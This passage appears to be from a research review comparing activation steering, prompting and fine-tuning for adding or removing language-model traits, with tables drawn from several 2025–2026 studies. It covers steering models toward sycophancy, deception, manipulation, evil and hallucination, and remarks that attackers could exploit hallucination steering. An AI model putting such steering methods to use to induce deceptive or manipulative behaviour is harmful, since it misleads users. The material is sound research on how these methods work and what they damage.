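The Llama 2 studies covered seven behaviours, and steering shifted some much more than others. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) tested steering on 50 behaviours in five categories to find out which kinds it can move. Style cues are surface habits such as writing in capitals or double spacing. Persona archetypes are stock characters such as a pirate or a vegan advocate. The personality traits come from the Big Five, a standard model in psychology. The misalignment behaviours include sycophancy, deception, manipulation, hallucination, narcissism and psychopathy. The public figures include Marie Curie, Albert Einstein and Alan Turing.

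The vectors follow the method in Anthropic's *Persona vectors*. For each behaviour, Bas and Novak wrote five prompts that call for it and five that call for its opposite or for neutral behaviour. They paired each prompt with 20 questions, took the difference of means at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, and steered at the same layer with strengths from 1 to 20. The prompt used for comparison was a single line, "You are", followed by a description of the persona and then the question. GPT-4.1 scored each reply from 0 to 100 for how strongly it showed the trait, and also scored its coherence and its relevance to the question.

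These are the average trait scores for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Category | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment behaviours | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering was slightly ahead on personality and misalignment and far behind on the other two. The results for style cues showed no clear pattern. Steering easily produced double spacing but often did worse than the baseline at capital letters.

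The steered replies were also much less relevant and coherent than the prompted ones. Relevance averaged 44.0, against 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models (Bas and Novak also prompted a GPT model), and coherence averaged 49.3, against about 88. A trait score of 90.8 is of little use to a developer if the model no longer answers the question. The relevance and coherence averages cover every trial, though, so the personality vectors alone may have lowered them less.

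Bas and Novak list fine-tuning as a third method but describe no training run and report no fine-tuning scores. The January 2026 revision, *What Can We Actually Steer?*, has the same abstract and file size as the original, so it is unlikely to have added either. The paper compares the other two methods for adding traits and does not test removal.

### Why more strength stops helping

As Bas and Novak raised the steering strength, trait scores rose, peaked at a low or moderate strength, and then fell. Coherence and relevance fell from the start and approached zero at the highest strengths. Only a few behaviours, mostly style cues, benefited from stronger steering.

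Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, worked out why something like this should happen, using a simplified language model that they could analyse exactly. In that model, steering at strength $\alpha$ changes the probability of each token $z$ from $p_0(z)$ to

$$p_\alpha(z) = \frac{p_0(z)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_w p_0(w)\,e^{\alpha M(w)}}$$

$M(z)$ measures how typical the token is of the trait. It is the token's average log probability after texts that show the trait, minus its average log probability after texts that do not. The denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

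Suppose a model describing a poem can choose from only three words. "Okay" has a probability of 70% and $M = 0$, "good" has 29% and $M = 1$, and "brilliant" has 1% and $M = 2$. At a steering strength of 2, the probabilities become 21%, 63% and 16%. At 5, "good" falls to 16% and "brilliant" rises to 83%. At 10, "brilliant" has 99.9%. As the strength increases, a word becomes more likely while its $M is above the probability-weighted average, and less likely once the average exceeds its $M$. Most words therefore rise and then fall, until one or a few have nearly all the probability.

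In this simplified model, the total probability of trait words never falls, however strong the steering. The drop in Bas and Novak's trait scores therefore needs another explanation, most likely that the text becomes incoherent. A reply that just repeats "brilliant" contains a trait word but doesn't flatter the reader. Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered real models and used a judge that answered only yes or no on whether the concept was present. In most cases, the concept's presence rose along an S-shaped curve and levelled off. In the exceptions, the most likely token was sometimes a dash or a full stop, and the output degenerated. Bas and Novak's judge graded on a 100-point scale, which may have made it more sensitive to incoherent text.

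The loss of relevance has a clearer cause. Each layer of a real transformer rescales its input to a standard size before using it, so when the steering vector is much larger than the activation, the rescaled input is almost entirely steering vector. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that, in the limit of infinite steering strength, the model's output does not depend on the prompt. At a strength of 200, the most likely next tokens under a sycophancy vector included "superior", "brilliant" and "impeccable".

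Weak pushes do much less damage. The simplified model starts out with the best predictions it can make, so near zero its prediction error grows with the square of the strength, and doubling a weak push roughly quadruples the damage, whether the vector is added or subtracted. Real models showed the same U-shaped curve around zero. Subtraction can also overshoot: if a developer builds the vector from flattering and harsh replies, subtracting too much of it will push the model towards the harshest words instead of leaving it neutral. The best strength also depends on the prompt, so any fixed setting will be too weak for some conversations and too strong for others.

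To make good settings easier to find, Bas and Novak tested whether a behaviour is easier to steer when its positive and negative examples lie further apart. They found no relationship across the 50 behaviours (a correlation of −0.045). Raj also failed to predict spillover from the angle between vectors. More data did help. The vegan persona peaked at a low strength with few examples but kept improving at higher strengths with more, probably because averaging over more examples removes noise from the vector.

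### Dispositions and knowledge as targets

Bas and Novak explain their results by distinguishing dispositions from knowledge. A disposition such as neuroticism affects how the model says things on any subject, so a constant push in one direction can produce it. Impersonating Marie Curie also requires facts, and which facts the model needs depends on the question. They conclude that steering can adjust a tendency but cannot supply knowledge that the context has not already activated.

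The mechanism is plausible. Llama 3.1 8B has evidently learned a good deal about these people, since it scored 89.1 when the prompt named them. But the steering vector is an average over many questions, and averaging keeps what the questions share, such as Curie's manner, while mostly cancelling what is specific to one, such as the date of a discovery. A prompt puts her name into the context, where every layer can use it to find the relevant fact, whereas the vector is only added at layer 15.

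The scores support the argument less well than the comparison with prompting suggests. Steering scored only about four points higher on misalignment (71.3), supposedly a matter of disposition, than on archetypes (67.1), supposedly a matter of knowledge. The prompting scores differ much more, at 88.7 for archetypes and 69.4 for misalignment. Meta trained Llama to be safe, so it may resist a prompt that tells it to be manipulative. In that case, steering looks good on misalignment because prompting did badly.

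Archetypes are also an odd test of knowledge, since playing a pirate is mostly a matter of talking like one, and playing a vegan advocate is mostly a matter of holding certain opinions. The order of the categories also changes when Bas and Novak describe their experiment on steering strength. In that experiment, archetypes and style cues peak highest, while personality and misalignment peak lower and decline sooner. They do not explain the discrepancy. Public figures come last in both accounts, so the most secure part of the finding is that it is hard to steer a model into a particular person.

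Bas and Novak count hallucination among the easiest behaviours to steer, with a score more than 60 points above prompting, and warn that attackers could exploit this. But a model with a coherence score of 49 will probably say many false things whichever direction it is steered in. Bas and Novak did not include random control vectors like Raj's, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the hallucination direction. Sycophancy also rose more under steering than under prompting, but incoherence is a less convincing explanation for that increase because incoherent text does not usually praise the user.

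Other work complicates the rule. *ExpertSteer* (2025) takes steering vectors from a more capable model and reports that they transfer its expertise to another. If that is right, the limit applies only to vectors taken from the model being steered. Removing a disposition can also remove knowledge, which is a more serious problem for anyone trying to remove one than steering's failure to make a model impersonate Marie Curie. In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, fine-tuning on a set of new facts raised a model's accuracy on them from about 6% to 93%. Steering against hallucination while the model ran, strongly enough to bring hallucination down to its baseline level, cut that accuracy to 37%. The vector had suppressed true statements along with invented ones.

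### The Big Five under three methods

Handa, Wu and colleagues compare all three methods, including fine-tuning, on the Big Five traits in *Personality Manipulation as a Cognitive Probe in Large Language Models*, which first appeared in 2025 as *Personality as a Probe for LLM Evaluation*. The traits are openness (curiosity and creativity), conscientiousness (organisation and discipline), extraversion (sociability and assertiveness), agreeableness (cooperation, trust and empathy) and neuroticism (anxiety and emotional instability).

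Psychologists developed the Big Five for people, and a language model's score may not mean the same thing as a person's. In *LLMs Aren't Human*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) checked models' answers to personality tests against six defining characteristics of personality and found that the answers fully met none of them. The scores can still show whether an intervention changed the way a model writes, which is enough to compare methods.

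Handa and colleagues used two small models, Google's Gemma-2-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They prompted the models with examples of all five traits, followed by an instruction to adopt one of them "strongly and clearly". For fine-tuning, they trained a separate LoRA adapter for each trait. They tested steering only on Gemma, trying layers 5, 10, 15 and 20 and searching for the best strength at each. Layer 15 worked best for four of the traits, and layer 10 for agreeableness.

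The prompts and adapters used only answers that showed the trait strongly, while the steering vectors also used a contrasting low-trait answer to each question, written by GPT-4.1 Mini. If anything, this extra data favoured steering.

A classifier scored each trait from 0 to 1. The team also gave the models 350 MMLU questions from seven subjects. The table shows how each method changed Gemma's trait score and its MMLU accuracy, in percentage points.

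| Trait | Prompting | LoRA | Steering | MMLU, prompting | MMLU, LoRA | MMLU, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | +0.91 | +0.78 | +0.64 | −6 | 0 | −14 |
| Agreeableness | +0.50 | +0.97 | +0.44 | −7 | −13 | −45 |
| Neuroticism | +0.97 | +0.95 | +0.50 | −8 | −15 | −25 |
| Openness | +0.24 | +0.21 | +0.10 | −7 | −9 | −3 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.81 | +0.78 | +0.29 | −7 | +1 | −43 |

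Steering had the smallest effect on every trait, with an average gain of 0.39, against 0.69 for prompting and 0.74 for LoRA. Handa and colleagues call its effectiveness "competitive", which is hard to reconcile with these figures. Steering also lowered MMLU scores by 26 points on average, while the other two methods lowered them by about 7 each.

The worst losses suggest that the steered model had partly stopped working. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing scores about 25%. A fall of 45 points would put Gemma below that unless it began above 70%, which is unlikely for a model with 2 billion parameters. It must often have failed to give a usable answer. Handa and colleagues nevertheless describe the steered text as coherent.

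They also ran BBQ, a test of social bias, using questions that do not contain enough information to answer. A positive score means that the model relied on stereotypes, and a negative one that it favoured answers that went against them. Steering towards agreeableness and steering towards neuroticism both shifted the score by exactly −29.7. Such different traits are unlikely to have the same effect on bias by coincidence, so the model may have broken down in the same way both times. The paper's combined stability score is not much help in spotting such failures, since it ranks steering for conscientiousness first among all the combinations even though this setting lowered Gemma's MMLU score by 43 points.

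The paper's results are more favourable to LoRA than its summary, which says that LoRA achieves the strongest traits at the expense of other abilities. On Gemma, LoRA lowered MMLU scores by about as much as prompting did on average, though the loss varied more from trait to trait. On Llama 3, neither method moved MMLU by more than 4 points, and LoRA changed traits more on average (0.75 against 0.65). The summary does fit the results on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, where Gemma gained about 8 points with prompting and lost about 6 with LoRA. But each of these changes amounts to only three or four of the 53 tasks used, and the team ran each benchmark once.

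Agreeableness is the trait closest to sycophancy. Training raised it by 0.97 in Gemma and 0.95 in Llama, while prompting raised it by only 0.50 and 0.32. Openness barely changed under any method. Handa and colleagues attribute this to the models being open by default, the same ceiling effect that Zeng and colleagues found with empathy. Handa's team did not try to lower openness or any other trait.

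### Where the two studies agree

Both studies found that steering can raise personality traits but damages the model's other abilities much more than prompting does. Bas and Novak found the damage in relevance and coherence, and Handa and colleagues found it in MMLU scores. The results differ on whether steering moves personality as far as prompting. Steering was 3 points ahead on Bas and Novak's 100-point scale, but well behind in Handa and colleagues' tests on Gemma.

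The prompts may account for some of the difference, since Handa and colleagues gave worked examples while Bas and Novak gave a single line. The settings matter too. Bas and Novak tried one layer, while Handa and colleagues tried four. Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, searched every layer of 14 models, raising the steering strength step by step until the text became less fluent. They also steered towards and away from each of the Big Five traits, which makes their study more relevant to removal.

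With this search, steering beat an established method of personality prompting in 11 of the 14 models. On Llama 3.1 8B, the model Bas and Novak used, steering scored 9.1 out of 10 and prompting 8.7. Prompting worked better on two of the larger Gemma models, and steering hardly worked on the smallest Gemma model. The result reversed a finding in *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025), by a team that included both Blas and Ferrara. That paper also reports that success on one kind of test, such as a questionnaire, carried over unevenly to open-ended answers or behaviour.

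Within the range of steering strengths that Blas and colleagues allowed, the traits mostly changed in proportion to the strength. In 89% of cases, a straight line explained at least 85% of the variation. This fits the inverted U if their search stopped before the peak. A developer who stays on that part of the curve can adjust a trait fairly predictably.

However, their fluency check tests whether sentences are well formed, not whether they are true or answer the question. In one of their examples, Llama 3.1 8B writes an essay about *Finding Nemo* under a sadism vector and describes Nemo's anxious father as "a master of manipulation and control", which would pass the check. The main test also limited replies to 64 tokens, which gave models little room to go off topic. Bas and Novak's relevance score would have been a useful addition.

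Blas and colleagues also steered models while giving them a personality prompt. The combination beat each method alone in 13 of the 14 models, by 6% to 22% over prompting. This is better evidence than the Llama 2 comparison for Turner's view that steering adds to the benefits of other methods, although he was referring to training. The overall score combines the results for raising and lowering a trait, so a strong effect in one direction can hide a weak one in the other.

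## SteerScope: 23 methods compared on effect and side effects

The Big Five provide only five targets, and a method can suit a few traits by luck. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested 500 targets at a time. Each was a short description of a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and the benchmark measured how well each method got Google's Gemma 2 models to work the concept into answers to ordinary requests. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the request and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is low if any one of them is low. Prompting came first, with an average of 0.894. Full fine-tuning scored 0.676, LoRA 0.615, and steering with a difference of means 0.239. The benchmark did not test knowledge, mathematics or safety, so a method could make a model worse in these areas without lowering its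 score.

Prompting also gained the most from a larger model. Its average rose from 0.71 on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma to 1.07 on the 9-billion one, while LoRA's fell slightly. Probes detected the concepts in a text almost perfectly (an AUROC of 0.94), but steering with the same directions scored 0.098, which should worry anyone who looks for a disposition with a probe. Sparse autoencoders, networks that split a model's activations into thousands of separate features, scored 0.165. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, later used a supervised procedure to choose and label the features, which brought sparse autoencoders close to LoRA's score, but they still scored well below prompting.

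### How SteerScope scores a method

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) kept the 500-concept design and the two Gemma 2 models, and added the missing measurements. Its evaluation suite, SteerScope, covers 23 methods: 19 ways of changing activations, two kinds of prompt, LoRA and full fine-tuning. For each concept, a language model wrote 72 pairs of training answers, one with the concept and one without. In the main prompting condition, a language model also wrote an instruction for each concept. The other prompt was one fixed sentence that told Gemma to bring in the concept even where it made no sense.

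SteerScope has 15 metrics. The effect is the rise in the concept score, on the same scale from 0 to 2, compared with the unsteered model. Eleven metrics cover side effects:

- relevance to the request and fluency
- general knowledge (MMLU), language understanding (SuperGLUE) and mathematics (MATH)
- obedience to precise instructions, such as a word limit (IFEval)
- truthfulness (TruthfulQA) and two measures of social bias (BBQ)
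- how often the model complies with harmful requests, and how often it refuses harmless ones

The other three measure transfer to new languages and dependence on the training examples.

To combine the side effects, Yang and colleagues convert each one into a share of its scale and take a plain average:

$$d_j = \frac{x_j(0) - x_j(\alpha)}{s_j}, \qquad \text{composite} = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{j=1}^{11} d_j$$

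Here $x_j(0)$ is the unsteered model's score on metric $j$, $x_j(\alpha)$ is its score at steering strength $\alpha$, and $s_j$ is the length of the scale (2 for relevance and fluency, 1 for the rest). Where a lower score is better, as with bias, SteerScope reverses the sign. If relevance falls from 1.9 to 1.5, MMLU accuracy falls from 60% to 55%, one bias score improves by 0.03, and nothing else changes, the three nonzero terms are 0.20, 0.05 and −0.03, and the composite is 0.22 / 11 = 0.02. An obvious loss of relevance almost disappears in the average, and the improvement in bias cancels part of the damage. A composite of 0.12 is therefore large, since it means the model has lost an average of 12% of the scale across eleven metrics.

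Yang and colleagues then plot the composite against the effect. A method with adjustable strength traces a curve, which usually rises as the strength increases. Prompting, LoRA and full fine-tuning have no strength setting, so each is a single point. A steering method beats prompting outright if any point on its curve has both a larger effect and a smaller composite.

### No steering method beat prompting outright

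None of them did on either model. A-PSR, a method trained to imitate what a prompt does inside the network, was the strongest case for steering. At its best overall setting, it raised the concept score by 1.20 points on the smaller Gemma model and 1.30 on the larger, with composite scores of 0.11 and 0.12.

Prompting does not beat A-PSR outright either, because A-PSR has the larger effect. The trade is easier to see on the 50 text concepts that Yang and colleagues used for their language tests. These are the results for English requests on the 9-billion-parameter model, with the last two columns also on a scale of 0 to 2:

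| Method | Gain in concept score | Relevance lost | Fluency lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored prompt | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Fixed prompt | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 |
| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| LoRA | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Difference of means | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |

The tailored prompt reduced relevance very little. The fixed prompt had about as much effect as A-PSR but reduced relevance two and a half times as much. Steering therefore does worse than a well-written prompt but can do better than a crude one, at least on relevance. This matters when interpreting the earlier comparisons, some of which used a one-line prompt.

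Difference of means did poorly. Most of the sycophancy and personality vectors in the studies so far were made this way, so those results probably understate what steering can do. Yang and colleagues suggest that such methods do worse because, unlike trained methods, they are built without feedback on what the model writes.

However, the better steering methods need more data than the tailored prompt, which needs no labelled answers. When Yang and colleagues cut the training set from 144 labelled answers per concept to 24, A-PSR raised the overall score on the larger model by 0.91, compared with 1.06 for the tailored prompt.

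The ranking also depends on how much each side effect counts. Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights for the eleven metrics and checked each time whether any steering setting beat the tailored prompt outright. With weights close to equal, none ever did. With weights drawn evenly from all possible combinations, the prompt stayed unbeaten in 99.8% of draws on the smaller model and 99.9% on the larger. When the draws put most of the weight on a few metrics, the figures fell to 88.6% and 92.1%. Some steering method could therefore be the better choice for a developer that cares about little besides mathematics, as a company that runs a mathematics tutor might.

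Changing the metrics' weights cannot correct for anything the suite doesn't measure, such as warmth. Methods that did well on most side-effect metrics did not reliably do well on refusals of harmless requests, and sometimes did worse.

### The same trade with styles of answering

*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 targets that are closer to dispositions, such as being empathetic, sceptical or authoritative. It compared a plain instruction with Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire that finds sparse-autoencoder features for a described behaviour and sets their values. The models answered 171 MMLU questions with their reasoning written out, and a judge scored each answer for behaviour and coherence on five-point scales.

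| | Llama 3.1 8B: behaviour | Coherence | MMLU | Llama 3.3 70B: behaviour | Coherence | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64% | 3.09 | 4.95 | 86% |
| Prompting | 2.98 | 4.63 | 66% | 3.11 | 4.95 | 87% |
| Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46% | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73% |
| Both | 3.86 | 2.52 | 53% | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79% |

When Sprejer and colleagues used Auto Steer to steer the smaller model to be educational and accessible, its accuracy fell to 25%, which is chance level. The larger model's accuracy fell less, by 12 points.

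But the prompts hardly changed the model's behaviour. On the 70-billion-parameter model they raised the behaviour score by 0.02, so it is not surprising that they did no damage. The effect was small partly because answers to exam questions are already professional and technical, so the scores for those targets had little room to rise. A fairer test would have strengthened the instructions until their effect matched Auto Steer's, then compared the damage. SteerScope's plot comes closer to that test because the tailored prompt has a large effect.

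### When the user writes in another language

Yang and colleagues built every intervention from English examples and tested it on the same requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. They compared each steered model with the unsteered model in the same language, so that a model writing worse Korean than English would not distort the result. The table shows results for the smaller Gemma, with English first and the average of the other four languages second.

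| Method | Gain in concept score | Relevance lost | Fluency lost | Overall gain retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored prompt | 0.96 → 1.03 | 0.11 → 0.20 | 0.01 → 0.02 | 100% |
| LoRA | 1.08 → 1.12 | 0.30 → 0.47 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 92% |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.17 → 0.88 | 0.68 → 0.69 | 0.10 → 0.08 | 68% |
| Difference of means | 0.31 → 0.31 | 0.27 → 0.61 | 0.26 → 0.58 | 46% |

With difference of means, the concept appeared just as strongly in the new languages, but the losses of relevance and fluency more than doubled. Less than half of the overall gain remained (last column) because the overall score is the harmonic mean of the scores for concept, relevance and fluency. If a reply scores 2 on all three and its relevance and fluency then drop to 1, its overall score falls from 2 to 1.2.

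This was the usual pattern. Of the 13 methods with a large enough effect to compare, 11 lost more relevance in the new languages than in English, and 9 lost more fluency. Yang and colleagues did not test the cause, but a plausible one is that models represent many concepts similarly across languages, so a direction found in English still corresponds to the same concept in Korean. Writing a relevant and fluent reply, however, depends on how well the model knows the language. A small model probably knows Korean less well than English, so steering that does little damage to its English replies may do more to its Korean ones.

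Full fine-tuning showed the opposite pattern, losing a quarter of its effect while its side effects stayed about the same. However, Yang and colleagues had the budget to fine-tune for only 20 concepts, and just 13 of them were suitable for this test. The gaps were smaller on the larger Gemma model. Difference of means kept 88% of its overall gain, A-PSR kept 96%, and the tailored prompt kept 95%.

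A developer who checked only whether the target behaviour had changed would have found nothing wrong in Korean, which is worrying for work on dispositions.

### Why a prompt may do less damage

Like activation steering, a prompt changes the output by changing the model's activations. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) measured these changes in *Steer Like the LLM*. They had a model write a reply under an instruction, for example to be sycophantic, and then ran the same reply through the model without the instruction. The difference between the two sets of activations is how much, and in what direction, the prompt shifted them at each token.

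The push was strong at the ends of sentences and at points where the reply could turn towards or away from flattery, but it barely affected other tokens. Ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token, including halfway through a name or a sum. In the layer where a constant vector was added, the activations ended up further from the prompted ones than they were without steering.

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, give a more precise account, based on attention, the mechanism through which each token takes in information from earlier ones. Every earlier token $j$ carries some content $u_j$, and the current token gives it a weight $a_j$ that depends on how well the two match. The result is a weighted average. An extra prompt token $p$ adds one term to the top and one to the bottom:

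$$o = \frac{\sum_j a_j u_j + a_p u_p}{\sum_j a_j + a_p}$$

Steering can change the weight and content of an existing token, but it doesn't add one. Suppose an existing token has weight 2 and content 1, and the prompt token would have weight 1 and content 4. Together they contribute a total weight of 3 and a weighted content of 2 × 1 + 1 × 4 = 6. A single token with weight 3 and content 2 contributes the same. Zhu and Zhu prove that a steering vector with this result exists whenever some change to the activation can alter the token's weight but not its content.

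The proof covers one attention head at one layer, with the rest of the context held fixed. The match between steering and prompting also depends on which later token attends to the steered one, and it gets worse as that later token's activation moves away from the one used to build the vector. Steering more tokens tends to make the match harder to keep, so adding a vector to every token is not a more thorough version of prompting.

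Together, the two papers suggest that prompting preserves capability because later tokens draw on an instruction only as much as their attention weights allow. In the middle of a calculation, an instruction about tone can get almost no weight. A vector added to every token isn't weighted this way, so it disturbs the calculation as well. Neither paper proves that this is the main reason, but both used the idea to design better steering methods, which partially tests it.

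### Steering that copies the prompt

Heyman and Vandeputte replaced the constant push with one that the model's own activation controls:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\lambda(h)\,v, \qquad \lambda(h) = \max(0,\; w \cdot h + b)$$

The vector $v$ still sets the direction and $\alpha$ the overall strength, but the learned parameters $w$ and $b$ now determine how much each token receives. If $w \cdot h + b$ is 1.8 at the start of a sentence and −0.4 in the middle of a date, the start of the sentence gets a push of 1.8$\alpha v$ and the date gets none. Training adjusts $v$, $w$ and $b$ until the steered activations resemble the prompted ones. It can also exclude replies where the prompt failed, so that the steering learns only from successful ones. A-PSR applies this in every layer, and S-PSR in one.

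They tested the methods on three traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination), trying to produce the traits in each case. For a fair comparison, they set each method's strength so that its replies were as coherent as the prompted ones. These are the average trait scores out of 100:

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
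| S-PSR | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained constant push, every layer | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| A-PSR | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompting | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

A-PSR closed the gap on this test, and on Qwen it did much better than prompting. So did constant vectors when Heyman and Vandeputte trained them to imitate the prompt and applied them in every layer. This weakens the argument that prompting has few side effects because it pushes unevenly. Heyman and Vandeputte's explanation is that later layers can redistribute an even push to the places where a prompt would have acted. When applied in only one layer, however, the uneven push beat the best constant one by 9 to 25 points.

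A-PSR scored higher than prompting on AxBench, with 0.871 against 0.731 on the smaller Gemma model and 1.120 against 1.075 on the larger. All of the improvement came from stronger expression of the concept. Relevance was lower than with prompting on both models, at 1.43 against 1.76 on the smaller one. The side effect that SteerScope's composite measured was therefore already visible in AxBench's component scores.

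Prompting kept a clear lead on some instructions about format. On the larger Gemma, the prompted model followed 86% of them, compared with 72% for the best steering method. A single direction can represent "use sections" but has trouble with "use exactly three sections", because the number changes between requests. Adding the steering method S-PSR to prompting raised the share of instructions followed from 86% to 93% on the larger Gemma and from 62% to 86% on Mistral 7B, though coherence on Mistral fell by 6 points out of 100.

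### Steering only the first few tokens

Zhu and Zhu copied a simpler feature of prompting, which is that it acts only at the start. Their Prefix Steering adds an ordinary difference-of-means vector to only the last token of the prompt or, in some versions, to that token and the next four. When a user asked for instructions to make a synthetic opioid, steering only the last prompt token made the model begin with "Sorry" and continue refusing.

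They tested it on four models, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and five tasks: refusing harmful requests, positive sentiment, politeness, and two ways of formatting the answer to a mathematics problem. Short prefixes often kept much of the control that steering every token gave, and the models did better on knowledge or mathematics. Steering throughout did produce more control in some cases. Adding a little more strength can partly make up for a shorter prefix. In the attention calculation, one push at position $j$ replaces a push of strength $\lambda$ at a whole set of positions $S$ if its strength is

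$$\beta = \lambda\,\frac{\sum_{i \in S} a_i}{a_j}$$

If position $j$ receives a quarter of the attention that goes to the set, the single push must be four times as strong. This scaling equalises the attention output only approximately, and Zhu and Zhu still chose the strengths for their main tests by trial.

The formatting tasks are the most informative because the model had to reason through a problem before it wrote the final line, so the steering had ended long before the behaviour appeared. Zhu and Zhu do not know why the effect lasts. Early steering may put the network into a lasting state, or it may change the first words of the reply, which then influence the rest. If it works through the opening words, a user's objection several turns later might undo it, but none of the tasks tested that.

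Prefix Steering is not among SteerScope's 23 methods, so nobody has tested it for the eleven side effects. Zhu and Zhu used one capability benchmark per task, and their tuning allowed any setting that kept at least 80% of the model's original score, a much looser limit than Raj's budgets.

### Expressing a concept and removing a tendency

SteerScope measures how well a method can add something to a model's answers that would rarely appear otherwise, such as a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge in a cake recipe. Removing a disposition is a different task because the model already shows the unwanted trait, such as flattery. SteerScope's targets also come from automatic labels for sparse-autoencoder features, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these labels tend to favour particular words and miss broader abstractions.

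The task also affects the side effects. The tailored prompts tell the model to bring in the concept even if it seems out of context, which makes its responses less relevant, as when a recipe mentions a bridge. Part of this loss might disappear if the aim were to remove flattery, because a frank review of an essay is no less relevant than a gushing one. The losses in knowledge and mathematics can't be explained this way.

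Yang and colleagues tested fine-tuning only narrowly. They used a small number of concepts, and they trained both LoRA and full fine-tuning only on answers that contained the concept. One of the steering methods they tested, RePS, learns from preferences, but none of the 23 methods fine-tunes the model's weights on preferences, as DPO does. Fine-tuning on preferences would be a more natural way to remove a habit.

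SteerScope reversed the vectors in one experiment, on MMLU with the smaller Gemma. Weak steering had sometimes improved the model's score, and reversing the direction removed the improvement or turned it into a loss. Panickssery and colleagues had found a similar asymmetry in Llama 2. The side effects of adding a trait are therefore a poor guide to those of removing it.

Zhu and Zhu's two formatting tasks come closer to testing whether a disposition can be removed. One required the model to put its final answer in a box, as is usual for mathematics problems, and the other required plain text. Prompting worked well for the box, but steering worked better for plain text. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the models already tend to box their answers, so the plain-text instruction has to override a habit. If that is right, prompting may lead on AxBench and SteerScope partly because some of the requests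 there opposed no existing habit, unlike an instruction to stop flattering people.

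## Side effects of steering across 67 behaviours

SteerScope's composite score averages eleven side effects, so a developer cannot tell from it which behaviour will change. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured each effect separately. They steered 67 behaviours of an assistant in turn, from empathy and thoroughness to writing tests for its code, and recorded what happened to the others. They call the resulting grid a cross-effect matrix, in which each cell gives the effect of steering the row's behaviour on the column's behaviour.

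### How the matrix works

Ong and colleagues used three models and built a difference-of-means vector for each behaviour from about 50 pairs of prompts. Many behaviours appear only in certain settings, so the 96 test prompts covered ambiguous requests, coding, questions about a document, emotional support, creative writing and borderline-harmful requests. For each vector, they found the widest range of strengths at which the text stayed coherent, then generated four replies to every prompt at each of five strengths, from subtracting the vector to adding it. Another model, Gemma 4 31B, scored every reply on all 67 behaviours, usually from 1 to 4.

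That makes 20 scores per prompt for each pair of behaviours. A straight line fitted to them has a slope, which is the change in score per unit of steering strength. Averaging the slopes over all prompts gives $M_{ij}$, the effect of steering behaviour $i$ on behaviour $j$. Multiplying by $w_i$, the width of the range of strengths, gives the total change in score:

$$\Delta_{ij} = w_i M_{ij}$$

If the strengths run from −0.04 to 0.04 and the empathy score rises by 5 points per unit of strength, the side effect on empathy is 0.08 × 5 = 0.4 points.

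Because each line covers subtraction as well as addition, the matrix is more relevant to removing a behaviour than most of the studies so far. However, it assumes that subtraction and addition have equal and opposite effects. Statistical tests rejected a straight line in 12% to 23% of cases, compared with the 5% expected by chance, but the curves were shallow.

### A third to a half of all pairs

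| | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviours that steering reliably moved | 52 | 52 | 47 |
| Pairs tested | 3,432 | 3,432 | 3,102 |
| Significant side effects | 1,124 (33%) | 1,676 (49%) | 1,562 (50%) |
| Median size, in points | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

On average, a vector changed about 22 other behaviours in the smallest model and 32 or 33 in the other two. The median effect was modest on a scale with a three-point range, but the strongest tenth of effects exceeded 0.75 points in the two larger models. In a small check, random vectors moved scores by only about 0.007, even at several times the normal strength.

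Initiative, meaning unrequested suggestions and next steps, was among the most entangled behaviours. When Ong and colleagues steered it in Gemma 3 4B, 36 other behaviours changed, compared with 9 when they steered the detection of harmful intent. Initiative also changed a great deal when they steered other behaviours, rising by 1.09 points when they steered the model to explain its policies more clearly and falling by 0.90 when they steered it towards minimal answers.

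In all three models, about 64% of the variation in the matrix lay along a single axis from elaborate to terse, with initiative, examples and step-by-step teaching at one end and brief, punchy answers at the other. Reply length accounted for at most 19% of the variation, so it doesn't fully explain this pattern. About half of the individual side effects came mostly from something other than this axis.

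The scores depend heavily on the judge. A second model from a different family ranked replies very similarly (a correlation of 0.93), but one researcher who rated 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores reached the team's agreement threshold on only four. The researcher started from ratings that a language model had drafted.

### Hedging, refusal and sycophancy

None of the 67 behaviours is called sycophancy. The closest are correcting a misconception and pushing back on a false premise, and none of the six prompt sets focuses on flattery or on users who object to an answer. The matrix is therefore weak evidence about the side effects of a sycophancy vector.

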